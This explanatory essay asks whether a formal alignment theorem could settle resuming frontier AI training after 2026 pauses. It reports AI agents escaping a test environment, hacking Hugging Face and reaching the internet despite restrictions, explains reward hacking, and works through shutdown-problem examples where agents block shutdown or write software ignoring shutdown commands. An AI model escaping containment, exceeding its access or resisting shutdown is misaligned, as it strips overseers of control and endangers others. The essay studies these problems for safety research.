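# Could a theorem about AI alignment settle whether to resume frontier AI development?

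## Pauses in AI development and the formal results that might end one

During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable AI models, each paused the training of new models for safety reasons. A pause here means a deliberate stop or delay in training or using more capable models, by one company or by agreement among many. A resumption decision is the choice to end a pause and go on to more capable models. Companies have so far based that choice on testing and repairs. Some researchers have hoped that a theorem about AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, could provide a firmer basis. A theorem would settle the decision if people with a wide range of reasonable prior views would all make the same choice after learning it.

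### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused first. In July its AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on the models the company meant to release next. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, dated the start of the pause to late July, so it was probably over before the public heard of it.

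The company pointed to the break-in and to early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, labels "Critical". According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the policy had committed OpenAI to pausing at that level, and the company had never before paused any development over safety. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would act on its own in the meantime (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026).

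OpenAI resumed work in stages, letting each kind restart once it met new security requirements. In mid-August its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold while staff ran smaller ones to check the safeguards and, in OpenAI's words, "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding".

A second pause began on 20 September, after an OpenAI agent in training reached the internet despite the company's restrictions. Kahn reported that before restarting, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and then put the system through more red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Training resumed on 1 October. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that by then OpenAI had tightened its security, set teams of AI agents to attack it, and fixed the flaws they found. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after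 security incident* (2026) noted that the company did not claim the new defences were impenetrable. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI had said it would not resume training the model that caused the incident.

No incident prompted Anthropic's pause. On 30 November its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The passage on the delay, reproduced on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), gives the two main purposes as better security for the files that make up the model and better alignment. Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety progress falls short by January, according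 to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026). The company's other research continues, according to *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (EconoTimes, 2026). One commenter on LessWrong wondered whether Anthropic had just reached a natural gap between training runs, which is hard for an outsider to rule out.

Amodei also described a smaller, recurring pause. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable successors (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Unlike the other pauses, which end when a company judges that it has done enough, this one has a fixed length.

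Neither company listed a theorem among its grounds for stopping or restarting. OpenAI cited monitoring, alignment and security, and Amodei cited security and alignment. Amodei wrote that no one can bring the risks to precisely zero, though the right choices can make them very small. How small is small enough, and how anyone would know, remain matters of judgement. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that two days after that post, OpenAI revealed that one of its unreleased models had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics. This raises the question of whether mathematics of that power could also establish how small the risks must be and whether a lab has made them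 that small.

OpenAI has asked for something looser than a proof. On 28 September, during its second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, but OpenAI treats them as an aspiration because new abilities emerge at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of those industries.

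### How training produces behaviour

The difficulty starts with how companies make these systems. A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. Before training, the weights are random, so the network produces gibberish.

In pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each word that might come next. The training program then compares this output with the word that in fact came next and computes a penalty, the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right word. If that probability was 0.5, the loss is about 0.7; if it was 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The program works out how the loss would change with a tiny change in each weight, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

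new weight = old weight − (step size) × (rate at which the loss rises with that weight)

Repeating this over trillions of words produces a network that predicts text well, and predicting text well requires a good deal of knowledge and skill.

In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug or finding a fact, and a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward. The program adjusts the weights so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The grader is an imperfect stand-in for what the developers want, so a model may learn to collect high rewards without achieving the intended outcome, which OpenAI and others call reward hacking. Even a correct grader can't guarantee that the model will behave as intended, because a penalty during training makes a behaviour less likely without ruling it out. In the September incident,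 IANS reported, the reward signal penalised the agent's behaviour, but the agent behaved that way anyway.

A trained network is an AI system whose behaviour comes from adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, rather than from instructions written by hand. Its developers can inspect every weight, but they cannot read from the weights what the network will do in a situation they have not tried. They can test it in many situations, but it may still behave differently in the next one.

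### Utility functions, policies and ideal agents

Most theorems about alignment concern formal models, which are mathematical objects much simpler than a trained network. One example is an ideal agent in a small, fully described environment.

A policy is a rule that gives, for every situation an agent might face, the action it takes there (or the probability of each action). A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that follows whichever available policy has the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by how probable it is under that policy. In symbols, for a policy π, outcomes o and a utility function U, the agent picks the π that maximises

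EU(π) = Σ P(o | π) × U(o)

where P(o | π) is the probability of outcome o if the agent follows π, and the sum runs over all outcomes.

Suppose an agent has to book a train, but its user has not said which of two stations to leave from. Asking takes a minute of the user's time and has utility 6. Guessing has a 70 percent chance of being right, with utility 10, and a 30 percent chance of being wrong, with utility 0. Its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so an agent that maximises expected utility guesses. If a wrong booking instead has utility −10, the expected utility of guessing falls to 7 − 3 = 4, and the same agent asks.

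Mathematicians like such agents because anyone who knows their utilities and probabilities can deduce what they will do, even in situations that no one has tested. The deduction holds only for agents of that sort. A trained network has a policy, since its weights determine how it responds to each input. But no one wrote a utility function for it, and it need not act as if it had one. In reinforcement learning, the training program uses a reward signal to change the weights. This reward resembles a utility function, but the finished network may end up with a different goal or no well-defined goal.

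### Theorems, assumptions and machine-checked proofs

A formal result, or theorem with stated assumptions, says that if the assumptions hold, a conclusion follows, and its proof gives the steps from one to the other. For example, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences among gambles meet a short list of conditions, then some utility function exists for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. One of these conditions, completeness, requires that given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The theorem is still true if some agent has no settled preference between some pairs of options, but it doesn't apply to that agent.

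OpenAI's second pause illustrates how a safety proof could fail through its assumptions. The company's safety case for the training run, as quoted by IANS, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitors did raise the alarm, according to EconoTimes, but the first assumption was false. A flawless proof based on the same two assumptions would not have kept the model off the internet. A proof removes doubt about the reasoning, but not about the premises. That is still worth a lot, since a long informal argument can go wrong at any step, but a reader of a safety theorem should look hardest at its assumptions.

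Proofs written for human readers can contain mistakes too. To guard against them, an author can write the proof in a formal language that a computer program called a proof checker, such as Lean, can check. The program accepts each step only if it follows by a fixed set of logical rules. The part of the program that has to be right is small enough for experts to inspect closely, so readers don't have to trust the author, who may be a stranger or an AI system. The checker cannot confirm that the formal statement captures what people meant by "safe", or that the assumptions fit a real system.

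A certificate is a proof, or an object that serves as one, that a small trusted program can check. For example, the factors 89 and 97 are a certificate that 8,633 is not prime. Finding them by hand takes some patience, but anyone who has them can quickly check the claim by multiplying them, without trusting whoever found them.

Outsiders have so far received little evidence about resumption decisions that they can check themselves. In October two safety evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, and the evaluators said they had not verified the fixes, according to BNN Bloomberg. If they had been given a certificate for a precisely stated property, they could have run the checker on it themselves.

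### Designs, certificates and impossibility proofs

Formal results about AI safety differ in what they cover, and so in how they could bear on a pause.

Some theorems show that every system built to a given design has a safety property. For example, a robot arm might have a limiter between its planning software and its motors that passes on the requested speed or one metre per second, whichever is lower. A one-line proof shows that the motors never receive a command above one metre per second. This holds even if the planner is a trained network that nobody understands, because the proof relies only on the limiter. Concluding that the arm itself stays slow requires the further assumption that the motors carry out their commands correctly. For capable agents, researchers have wanted properties that are much harder to define than a top speed, above all corrigibility, a disposition to accept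 correction and shutdown and to keep the means of correction working. A theorem of this sort could in principle help directly in deciding whether to resume, since it would be available before training begins, but training would then have to produce a system that fits the design.

A certificate for a particular system's actions has a narrower reach. A delivery drone, for example, might have to submit a proof with each planned route that the route stays clear of restricted airspace. A small program on board checks the proof, and the drone takes off only if the proof passes. Nobody has to understand how the drone plans its routes or show that all its plans are good, because it can't fly a route without a valid proof. But the proof relies on a map and a wind forecast. If the map leaves out a new restriction, the drone can fly into restricted airspace with a valid proof. Researchers who favour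 guaranteed-safe AI want to extend this approach to powerful systems, with a mathematical description of the world in place of the map. Such certificates bear less directly on a decision to resume development, because they cover one action at a time and the system has to exist before it can act. They would also have to apply during training. Both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents with models it was still developing or testing, so checking only the actions of released products would have been too late.

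Other theorems prove that some guarantee is impossible. For example, no checker can correctly report, for every program, whether that program will ever delete a file. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of the prediction. It would delete a file if the checker output "never", and otherwise quit without deleting anything, so the checker would be wrong about it. A question like this, which no single algorithm can answer correctly in every case, is called undecidable. Many individual programs are still easy to judge, such as one that contains no instruction to delete anything.

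Amodei wrote that he believes people can build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. To persuade him never to resume, an impossibility proof would have to show that no safe system of the relevant power exists, or that no developer could find one. The file-deletion theorem gives him no reason to change his mind, because it rules out a universal test for safe programs but doesn't rule out the programs themselves.

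## What it would take for a theorem to settle the decision

To settle the decision to resume, a theorem has to bring people who start with very different views to the same choice. Each person's choice depends mostly on how likely they think a catastrophe is if development resumes, and on the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept. A theorem about safety can change their estimate of the risk, but it has much less effect on how much risk they would accept, which depends on how much they value the benefits of AI and what they expect to lose by waiting.

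### How far apart people start

Estimates of the danger vary widely. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, as an alternative to seeing it as a potential superintelligence, an AI far smarter than people at every cognitive task. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent, without claiming precision. Irving was until recently chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

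Many researchers fall somewhere in between. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences. If AI comes to outperform humans at everything, 38 percent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 percent or more.

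People disagree just as widely about how much risk is acceptable. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and want an international halt, call even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a very different limit by counting years of life. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and extend this to 1,400. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching gives people more expected years than never launching as long as

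(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same arithmetic would put the limit at 33 percent. The calculation leaves out future generations, and anyone who gives them much weight would accept far less risk. It also compares launching now with never launching. Once Bostrom allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk, a delay is often worthwhile, typically of a few years.

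People also disagree about whether development would ever restart after a pause. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argued that a pause would probably cause AI investment to collapse, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than running a moderate risk of extinction. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thought a halt was unlikely to last extremely long, since people don't forget about something so valuable. Someone who agrees with wolajacy will accept a higher risk to avoid a pause or to end one early. A proof that some AI design is safe wouldn't show how investors would behave after a pause.

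### Results that fall short of settling

Most results that matter to a decision don't settle it. Suppose two people would each resume development if they thought the risk was 10 percent or less. A new theorem lowers one person's estimate from 50 percent to 30, and the other's from 12 percent to 8. Before the theorem, both would have waited. Now the first would still wait but the second would resume, so they disagree about what to do.

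A theorem might also license only a limited step. Everyone might agree that it justifies one monitored training run of a fixed size, while still disagreeing about what should follow. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) makes a similar distinction for treaties that cap the computing power used in training, between a "relaxation condition", which raises the cap when met, and a "termination condition", which ends the agreement. Finke expects a series of gradual increases. Under such a treaty, a modest theorem could be useful repeatedly without anyone agreeing that AI development in general is safe.

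A discouraging proof can also divide people. If it showed that safety research had gone about as far as it could, and the remaining risk was substantial, it could persuade one reader to go ahead and another to give up. In Bostrom's model, when further safety work brings little benefit, waiting mostly means more deaths, so the best time to launch is usually sooner. If the risk is extremely high, however, the model's best choice is never to launch. Amodei, by contrast, has said that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible.

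### The argument from a proof to resumption

To conclude from a theorem that development should resume, a person needs to accept five premises:

1. The proof is correct.
2. The theorem's assumptions hold of the system that training produces.
3. The property it establishes is enough to avert catastrophe.
4. The protection lasts through updates to the system, through its successors, and through what other developers build.
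5. The people who make the decision can check the proof and accept its relevance.

A proof checker can remove almost all doubt about whether the proof is correct. It is much harder to establish whether the proof's assumptions hold for a trained network, because nobody wrote down the network's behaviour for a mathematician to reason about.

Whether the property is enough depends on what people fear. An AI system that always lets its operators shut it down could still help one of them make a biological weapon. The operators might also notice trouble too late for a shutdown to help. Scher and colleagues argue that even if researchers solved alignment quickly, governments would need years to deal with misuse, mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

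One response is to prove something stronger. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposed proofs that specific harms, such as an AI system launching a nuclear war, are impossible under the laws of physics. He contrasted this with the weaker kind of proof that persuades a judge. With such a proof for every serious harm, nobody would need to argue separately that the property was enough. But these proofs would need assumptions about the physical world, so much of the doubt would move to whether those assumptions hold.

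Durability matters because the point of resuming is to build more capable models. A theorem about the next model is of limited use unless it also covers later models or someone can prove a new theorem for each one. A theorem about one design also doesn't protect anyone from a competitor who uses another. If the safe design costs more or performs worse, competitors have a reason to avoid it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of given ability falls threefold each year. If that continued for five years, the same training would take about 1/243 of the computation, and many more people could afford to train such a model without the safe design.

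The last premise is partly political. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet any condition for relaxing a treaty, whatever its purpose, and others to work to keep it unmet. If the condition were a theorem, a company would have an incentive to find the weakest definition of "safe" that officials would accept, then prove safety in that sense. A proof checker would correctly accept the proof, however weak the definition.

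Under an international agreement, one government's refusal may be enough to block a change. The full version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty that puts an Executive Council in charge, at first made up of the United States and China. Its technical body could adjust the limits on training, but either country could veto the adjustment, and both would have to agree to any amendment. A proof would therefore have to convince both governments to change the limits or the treaty.

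Secrecy adds to the problem. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) doubts that countries could easily set up joint institutions to evaluate safety and approve further development without sharing algorithms and other commercial secrets. A proof would not by itself remove this difficulty, because an inspector checking a proof about a particular network or training method would ordinarily need an exact description of it, which its owner wants to hide.

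### A worked example

A theorem could lower the estimated risk of resuming development even if people doubted parts of the argument. Suppose, for illustration, that someone puts the risk of catastrophe from resuming at 20 percent. They treat the proof as certainly correct because a program has checked it. They put the probability that its assumptions hold for the trained system at 0.7. If the assumptions hold, they put the probability that the proven property is enough to avert catastrophe at 0.8, and if it is enough, the probability that the protection lasts at 0.9. The calculation leaves out whether officials accept the proof, because that affects their decision but not how dangerous resuming would be.

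The probability that all three hold is

0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504

To keep things simple, suppose also that the risk falls to zero if all three hold and returns to the original 20 percent if any of them fails. The remaining risk is then

0.20 × (1 − 0.504) ≈ 0.099, or about 9.9 percent.

So the theorem halves the risk, but a person whose limit is 1 percent would still refuse to resume. To bring the risk down to 1 percent, the probability q that all three hold would have to satisfy 0.20 × (1 − q) = 0.01, which gives q = 0.95. If the three were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 0.983. Removing all doubt about only the assumptions would still leave a risk of 5.6 percent.

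The same calculation gives very different answers to people who start elsewhere:

| Risk before the theorem | Risk after it, if all three hold with probability 0.504 | Probability of all three needed to reach 1% | Probability needed for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 20% | 9.9% | 0.95 | 0.983 |
| 50% | 24.8% | 0.98 | 0.993 |
| 90% | 44.6% | 0.989 | 0.996 |

Someone who starts at 2 percent can have serious doubts about every step and still get to 1 percent, while someone who shares Irving's estimate has to be more than 99 percent sure of each step. The gap is probably wider in practice than the table suggests, because people who expect catastrophe often do so because they think nobody understands trained networks well enough, which is also a reason to doubt that a theorem's assumptions describe those networks.

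The assumption about what happens when a premise fails is crude and could mislead in either direction. A system that almost fits the assumptions may be safer than one that nobody analysed. But a company that trusts its theorem may cut back on monitoring, which would leave it worse off than before if the theorem did not apply. The premises may also be most likely to fail where AI is most dangerous. If the risk when a premise fails were 30 percent, the remaining risk would be 0.496 × 0.30, or about 14.9 percent.

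A 20 percent baseline is high for a single decision. Published estimates usually concern the overall risk from AI, and ending one pause might add only part of it. People who think so can use a row with a lower baseline risk, but then it also matters how many such decisions will follow.

### What published proposals require

None of the best-known proposals for restraining AI requires a theorem before development can proceed. Most rely on people to judge whether the risk has become low enough, and they differ on who should judge and on what evidence.

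Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions in their treaty. Alignment researchers would have built a record over years of solving alignment problems, and experts would agree on methods that work for superintelligence. There would also be strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI, and a single internationally monitored project would carry out further development. None of these conditions requires a theorem. A theorem might help experts agree, but it isn't sufficient, because a proof can't replace years of experience or stop a terrorist from misusing a model.

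The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, printed in full in Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, sets fewer conditions. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, along with "strong public buy-in". Again, a theorem could contribute to the consensus without being necessary for it. A proof would not necessarily win public support, since few members of the public could follow it and they might object to superintelligence for other reasons. The organisers' polling, which Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, found that 64 percent agreed with the statement and 5 percent favoured the status quo.

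A theorem could come closest to being sufficient by the standard of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wrote that the group's main goal is to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely. A theorem would meet that standard if people were also highly confident that it applied to real systems, that the property it proved was enough for safety, and that the protection would last. Other evidence could also meet the standard, so a theorem isn't necessary.

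Lifland expects the work to take many years, and the group's scenario *AI 2040* has the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by a decade, from 2030 to 2040. But Lifland would also have the United States resume without high confidence if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, though as slowly as it could without losing. That decision would depend on a rival government's behaviour, which no alignment theorem describes.

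In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so, but he doesn't want a general halt. He believes that if companies spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk. The legislative principles in his November essay, which Lifland quotes, would make companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access, and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

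In this scheme a theorem is neither necessary nor sufficient, but it could be valuable evidence. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods auditors use to evaluate them. A proof checker is less likely to fall behind, because the rules for checking a proof stay the same however capable the system is. Auditors would still have to check whether the theorem's assumptions were true. Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. The wait would end on a set date unless an agency extended it, so ending it would not require a finding that the model is safe.

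Some companies already promise to stop development under certain conditions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Meta's commitment to stop if a model reaches a critical level of risk that the company cannot mitigate. If a model looks uniquely able to carry out a threat, Meta would pause while it investigated whether other barriers to catastrophe remained. The review calls this process clear but asks for more detail on how Meta would stop development and contain the model. Meta could restart after an ordinary investigation and would not need a theorem.

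Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes "red-lighting" (halting further progress) from "green-lighting" (approving the next step once it is safe enough). A regime that only halts progress can put off the question of what counts as safe, but Carlsmith warns that the question could quickly become urgent if the halt is leaky. Carlsmith does not specify what evidence would justify a green light, so a theorem is again neither necessary nor sufficient.

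Finke comes nearest to writing theorems into a treaty. In one option, a council of experts would judge progress on a list of problems in pure mathematics, modelled on the Millennium Prize Problems, whose solutions would provide a foundation for safe AI. Another option is to require AI with provable guarantees. As an example, Finke describes a plan by Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to extract the algorithm a trained network has learned and then prove that it meets safety requirements. The condition for ending the treaty might be that developers do this for AI systems that deliver a good part of the economic benefit of unrestricted ones. Without the economic requirement, a proof about a trivially simple AI could end the treaty.

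Finke does not specifically recommend either option or consider any such condition sufficient on its own. The paper also grades conditions on accuracy (whether they track the level of risk) and verifiability (whether everyone can tell when they have been met). Progress in safety and preparedness, which includes the mathematical options, scores high on accuracy and medium on verifiability. A fixed time limit scores low on accuracy and high on verifiability. A list of theorems would be easier to verify than most conditions about safety progress, but its accuracy would depend on how well the experts chose the problems before anyone knew the solutions.

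Past treaties offer little help. Finke looked at arms-control and environmental agreements, including the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty because it had achieved its purpose. Finke recommends a five-year limit on training, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The parties would have to agree to the conditions. If they failed to agree, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end, in which case development might resume without anyone having found it safe.

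### The dispute over safety cases

If a theorem is too much to require, a safety case might be a reasonable substitute, since it can combine proofs with tests and expert judgement. OpenAI's September proposal would have companies work towards one. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post on the AI Futures Project's blog, that safety cases are a bad basis for deciding when to continue development. Westover criticises a system in which a company must argue convincingly, before deploying a model, that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns.

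Westover's most serious objection is that nobody currently knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, "even in theory". Auditors would have to make judgements without settled principles while companies pressed them to approve their models. Westover thinks the likely result is a kind of safetywashing, where companies carry on dangerously with official approval. Different auditors might also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety.

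Westover argues that better auditing would not be enough. Suppose a magic box could correctly predict whether deploying a given model would cause direct harm. A company that paused only when the box predicted harm could still have its algorithms stolen, and the thieves might build something dangerous with them. The company would also stop late, leaving little time to negotiate with other countries, and rivals might find a promise to stop in the future less convincing than a company that had already stopped. A theorem about deployment would be something like this box for one model, so even a perfect theorem would not solve these problems.

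Westover would rather start with restrictions that don't depend on anyone's judgement of a model, such as a ban on using any model less than six months old for AI research and a cap on the computing power companies use for that research. Meanwhile, researchers would develop a science of risk assessment, and governments would seek an international ban until there was a science of building powerful AI safely. This approach delays the need for a convincing safety argument, but ending the ban would still require one.

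Safety cases also worry people on the other side. Westover concedes that a demanding standard could keep a country paused for too long, letting an adversary build powerful AI first and delaying the benefits for everyone. Lifland, at the same organisation, wants the government to be able to block dangerous models even though risk is hard to judge. Lifland expects contested judgement calls and many other problems, but thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work in the public's interest.

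Others ask for more than a convincing argument. An essay in the magazine Nautilus argued that, given the stakes, merely probabilistic confidence in control and alignment is unacceptable and companies should provide positive proof of safety before deployment. The obvious reply is that no technology meets such a standard. Aircraft engineers rely on well-tested theories of lift and metal fatigue, and on a long record of investigating accidents, rather than on proof that a new aircraft will never crash.

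Even some of the strongest supporters of a ban accept this reply. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It*, answers "No". It gives the example of the rowhammer attack on computer memory. According to the circuit diagram, a program that cannot write to a memory cell cannot change it. In real chips, rapidly changing the cells on either side can electrically alter the contents of the one in the middle. A valid proof about the diagram can therefore fail to hold for the chip. The supplement adds that a proof that all will go well would probably not be worth pursuing even if it were possible. It argues for stopping because the danger is extreme at the present level of knowledge, not because all risk must be removed.

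This reply answers the Nautilus essay but not Westover, who never asked for proof. Westover wants risk assessment to become a mature science, as it is for aircraft. Amodei's claim that the right choices can make the risks very small also needs some support of this kind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that it amounts to trusting excellent operations and a moderate amount of caution.

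A theorem that falls well short of settling the decision could still help. If someone proved that an ideal agent of a certain design is both capable and willing to accept shutdown, we would have at least one explanation of how a powerful system could be safe in theory. Auditors would know which assumptions to test in a real system, and a company that could not show that those assumptions held would find it harder to get approval with a vague argument. Irving wants a pause now because he doubts that people will resolve the deepest disagreements about AI in time. If he is right, governments may have to decide when to end the pause while those disagreements persist, and evidence that narrows them would help even if some people still refused to resume.

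## Corrigibility and the theorems that make the shutdown problem hard

Researchers have been looking for an agent that is both capable and willing to accept shutdown for more than a decade, and many of the theorems they have proved concern why it is hard to find. The standard statement of the goal comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they require at least the following:

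1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, if they break, or at least tells the programmers that they have broken.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems. Any new agents it creates must be corrigible too.

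Soares and colleagues thought that failing to produce corrigible agents would be reason enough to give up on a project. Applied to a pause, that standard would make corrigibility a necessary condition for resuming development.

### What corrigibility is not

Many systems are easy to switch off without being corrigible. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that doesn't know people could shut it down and can't stop them, so its goals make no difference to whether it shuts down. An agent's goals start to matter once it understands what a shutdown button does and can interfere with it.

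Obeying shutdown orders is also not enough, because an agent that always obeys them could still talk its operators out of giving one or leave a broken shutdown button unrepaired.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves with two small examples that corrigibility and good values don't guarantee each other. In the first, a corrigible assistant always waits for approval, but it still does harm because its overseer approves everything, including an action worth −2 when shutdown would have been worth −1. In the second, an assistant disables its off switch and then does something mildly useful, so people benefit but lose control of it.

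To make the problem simple enough to analyze mathematically, Soares and colleagues considered an agent with a single shutdown button. They wanted a utility function that met five requirements: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, has no incentive to prevent the pressing, has no incentive to cause it, builds only agents that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. They knew of no function that met all five.

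### Why a payoff for shutdown is not enough

Suppose an agent expects 100 units of utility if left running, and its designers choose how many units shutdown pays. If the agent leaves the button alone, people will press it with probability 0.5. For 1 unit the agent can block the button for certain, and for 1 unit it can get the button pressed for certain. Its expected utility is then:

| Shutdown pays | Leave the button alone | Block it | Get it pressed |
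|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 99 | 59 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| 140 | 120 | 99 | 139 |

With a shutdown payoff of 60, the agent tries to keep the button from being pressed, and with a payoff of 140, it seeks shutdown. An agent that seeks shutdown but cannot reach its own button might do something destructive to make people press it. Soares and colleagues proved that both incentives arise more generally. If an action lowers the chance of a press but loses the agent some utility, there is always a payoff low enough to make the agent take it, and if an action raises the chance, there is always a payoff high enough.

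With these numbers, any shutdown payoff between 98 and 102 keeps the agent from interfering. The range shrinks as interference gets easier, and a very capable agent would probably find it easy. A fixed payoff also stops working if the agent finds an opportunity that raises its expected payoff from continuing to run from 100 to 1,000, because it again has a reason to prevent shutdown.

An agent whose payoff is the same whether or not its shutdown button is pressed still has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose the button breaks and repairing it reduces the agent's payoff by 1 unit. The agent gets 100 if it leaves the button broken and keeps running, but only 99 if it repairs the button, whether or not anyone then presses it.

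### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A superintelligent AI could take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed removing its motive to do so by making it indifferent to being destroyed.

Soares and colleagues studied a version that adjusts the payoff automatically. Let U_N be the agent's normal utility, U_S a utility that rewards proper shutdown, and a what the agent does before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button. Its overall utility is

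U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

where f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a].

The correction f adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The expected utility of a is therefore E[U_N | not pressed; a] whether or not the button is pressed, so the agent won't sacrifice any normal utility to change the chance of a press. If someone does press the button, the agent shuts down, because f doesn't depend on anything it does afterwards.

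Soares and colleagues nevertheless judged the method inadequate. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machines. Software that halts the machines on shutdown gives the agent a normal utility of 99 and a shutdown utility of 0. Software that ignores shutdown commands is slightly easier to write, so its normal utility is 100, but its shutdown utility is −1,000 because the machines would keep running. The correction cancels this penalty. If the shutdown button is pressed, the agent gets −1,000 + (100 + 1,000) = 100 for the software that ignores shutdown commands and 0 + (99 − 0) = 99 for the software that obeys them. It therefore writes software that ignores shutdown commands, and would do so however large the penalty.

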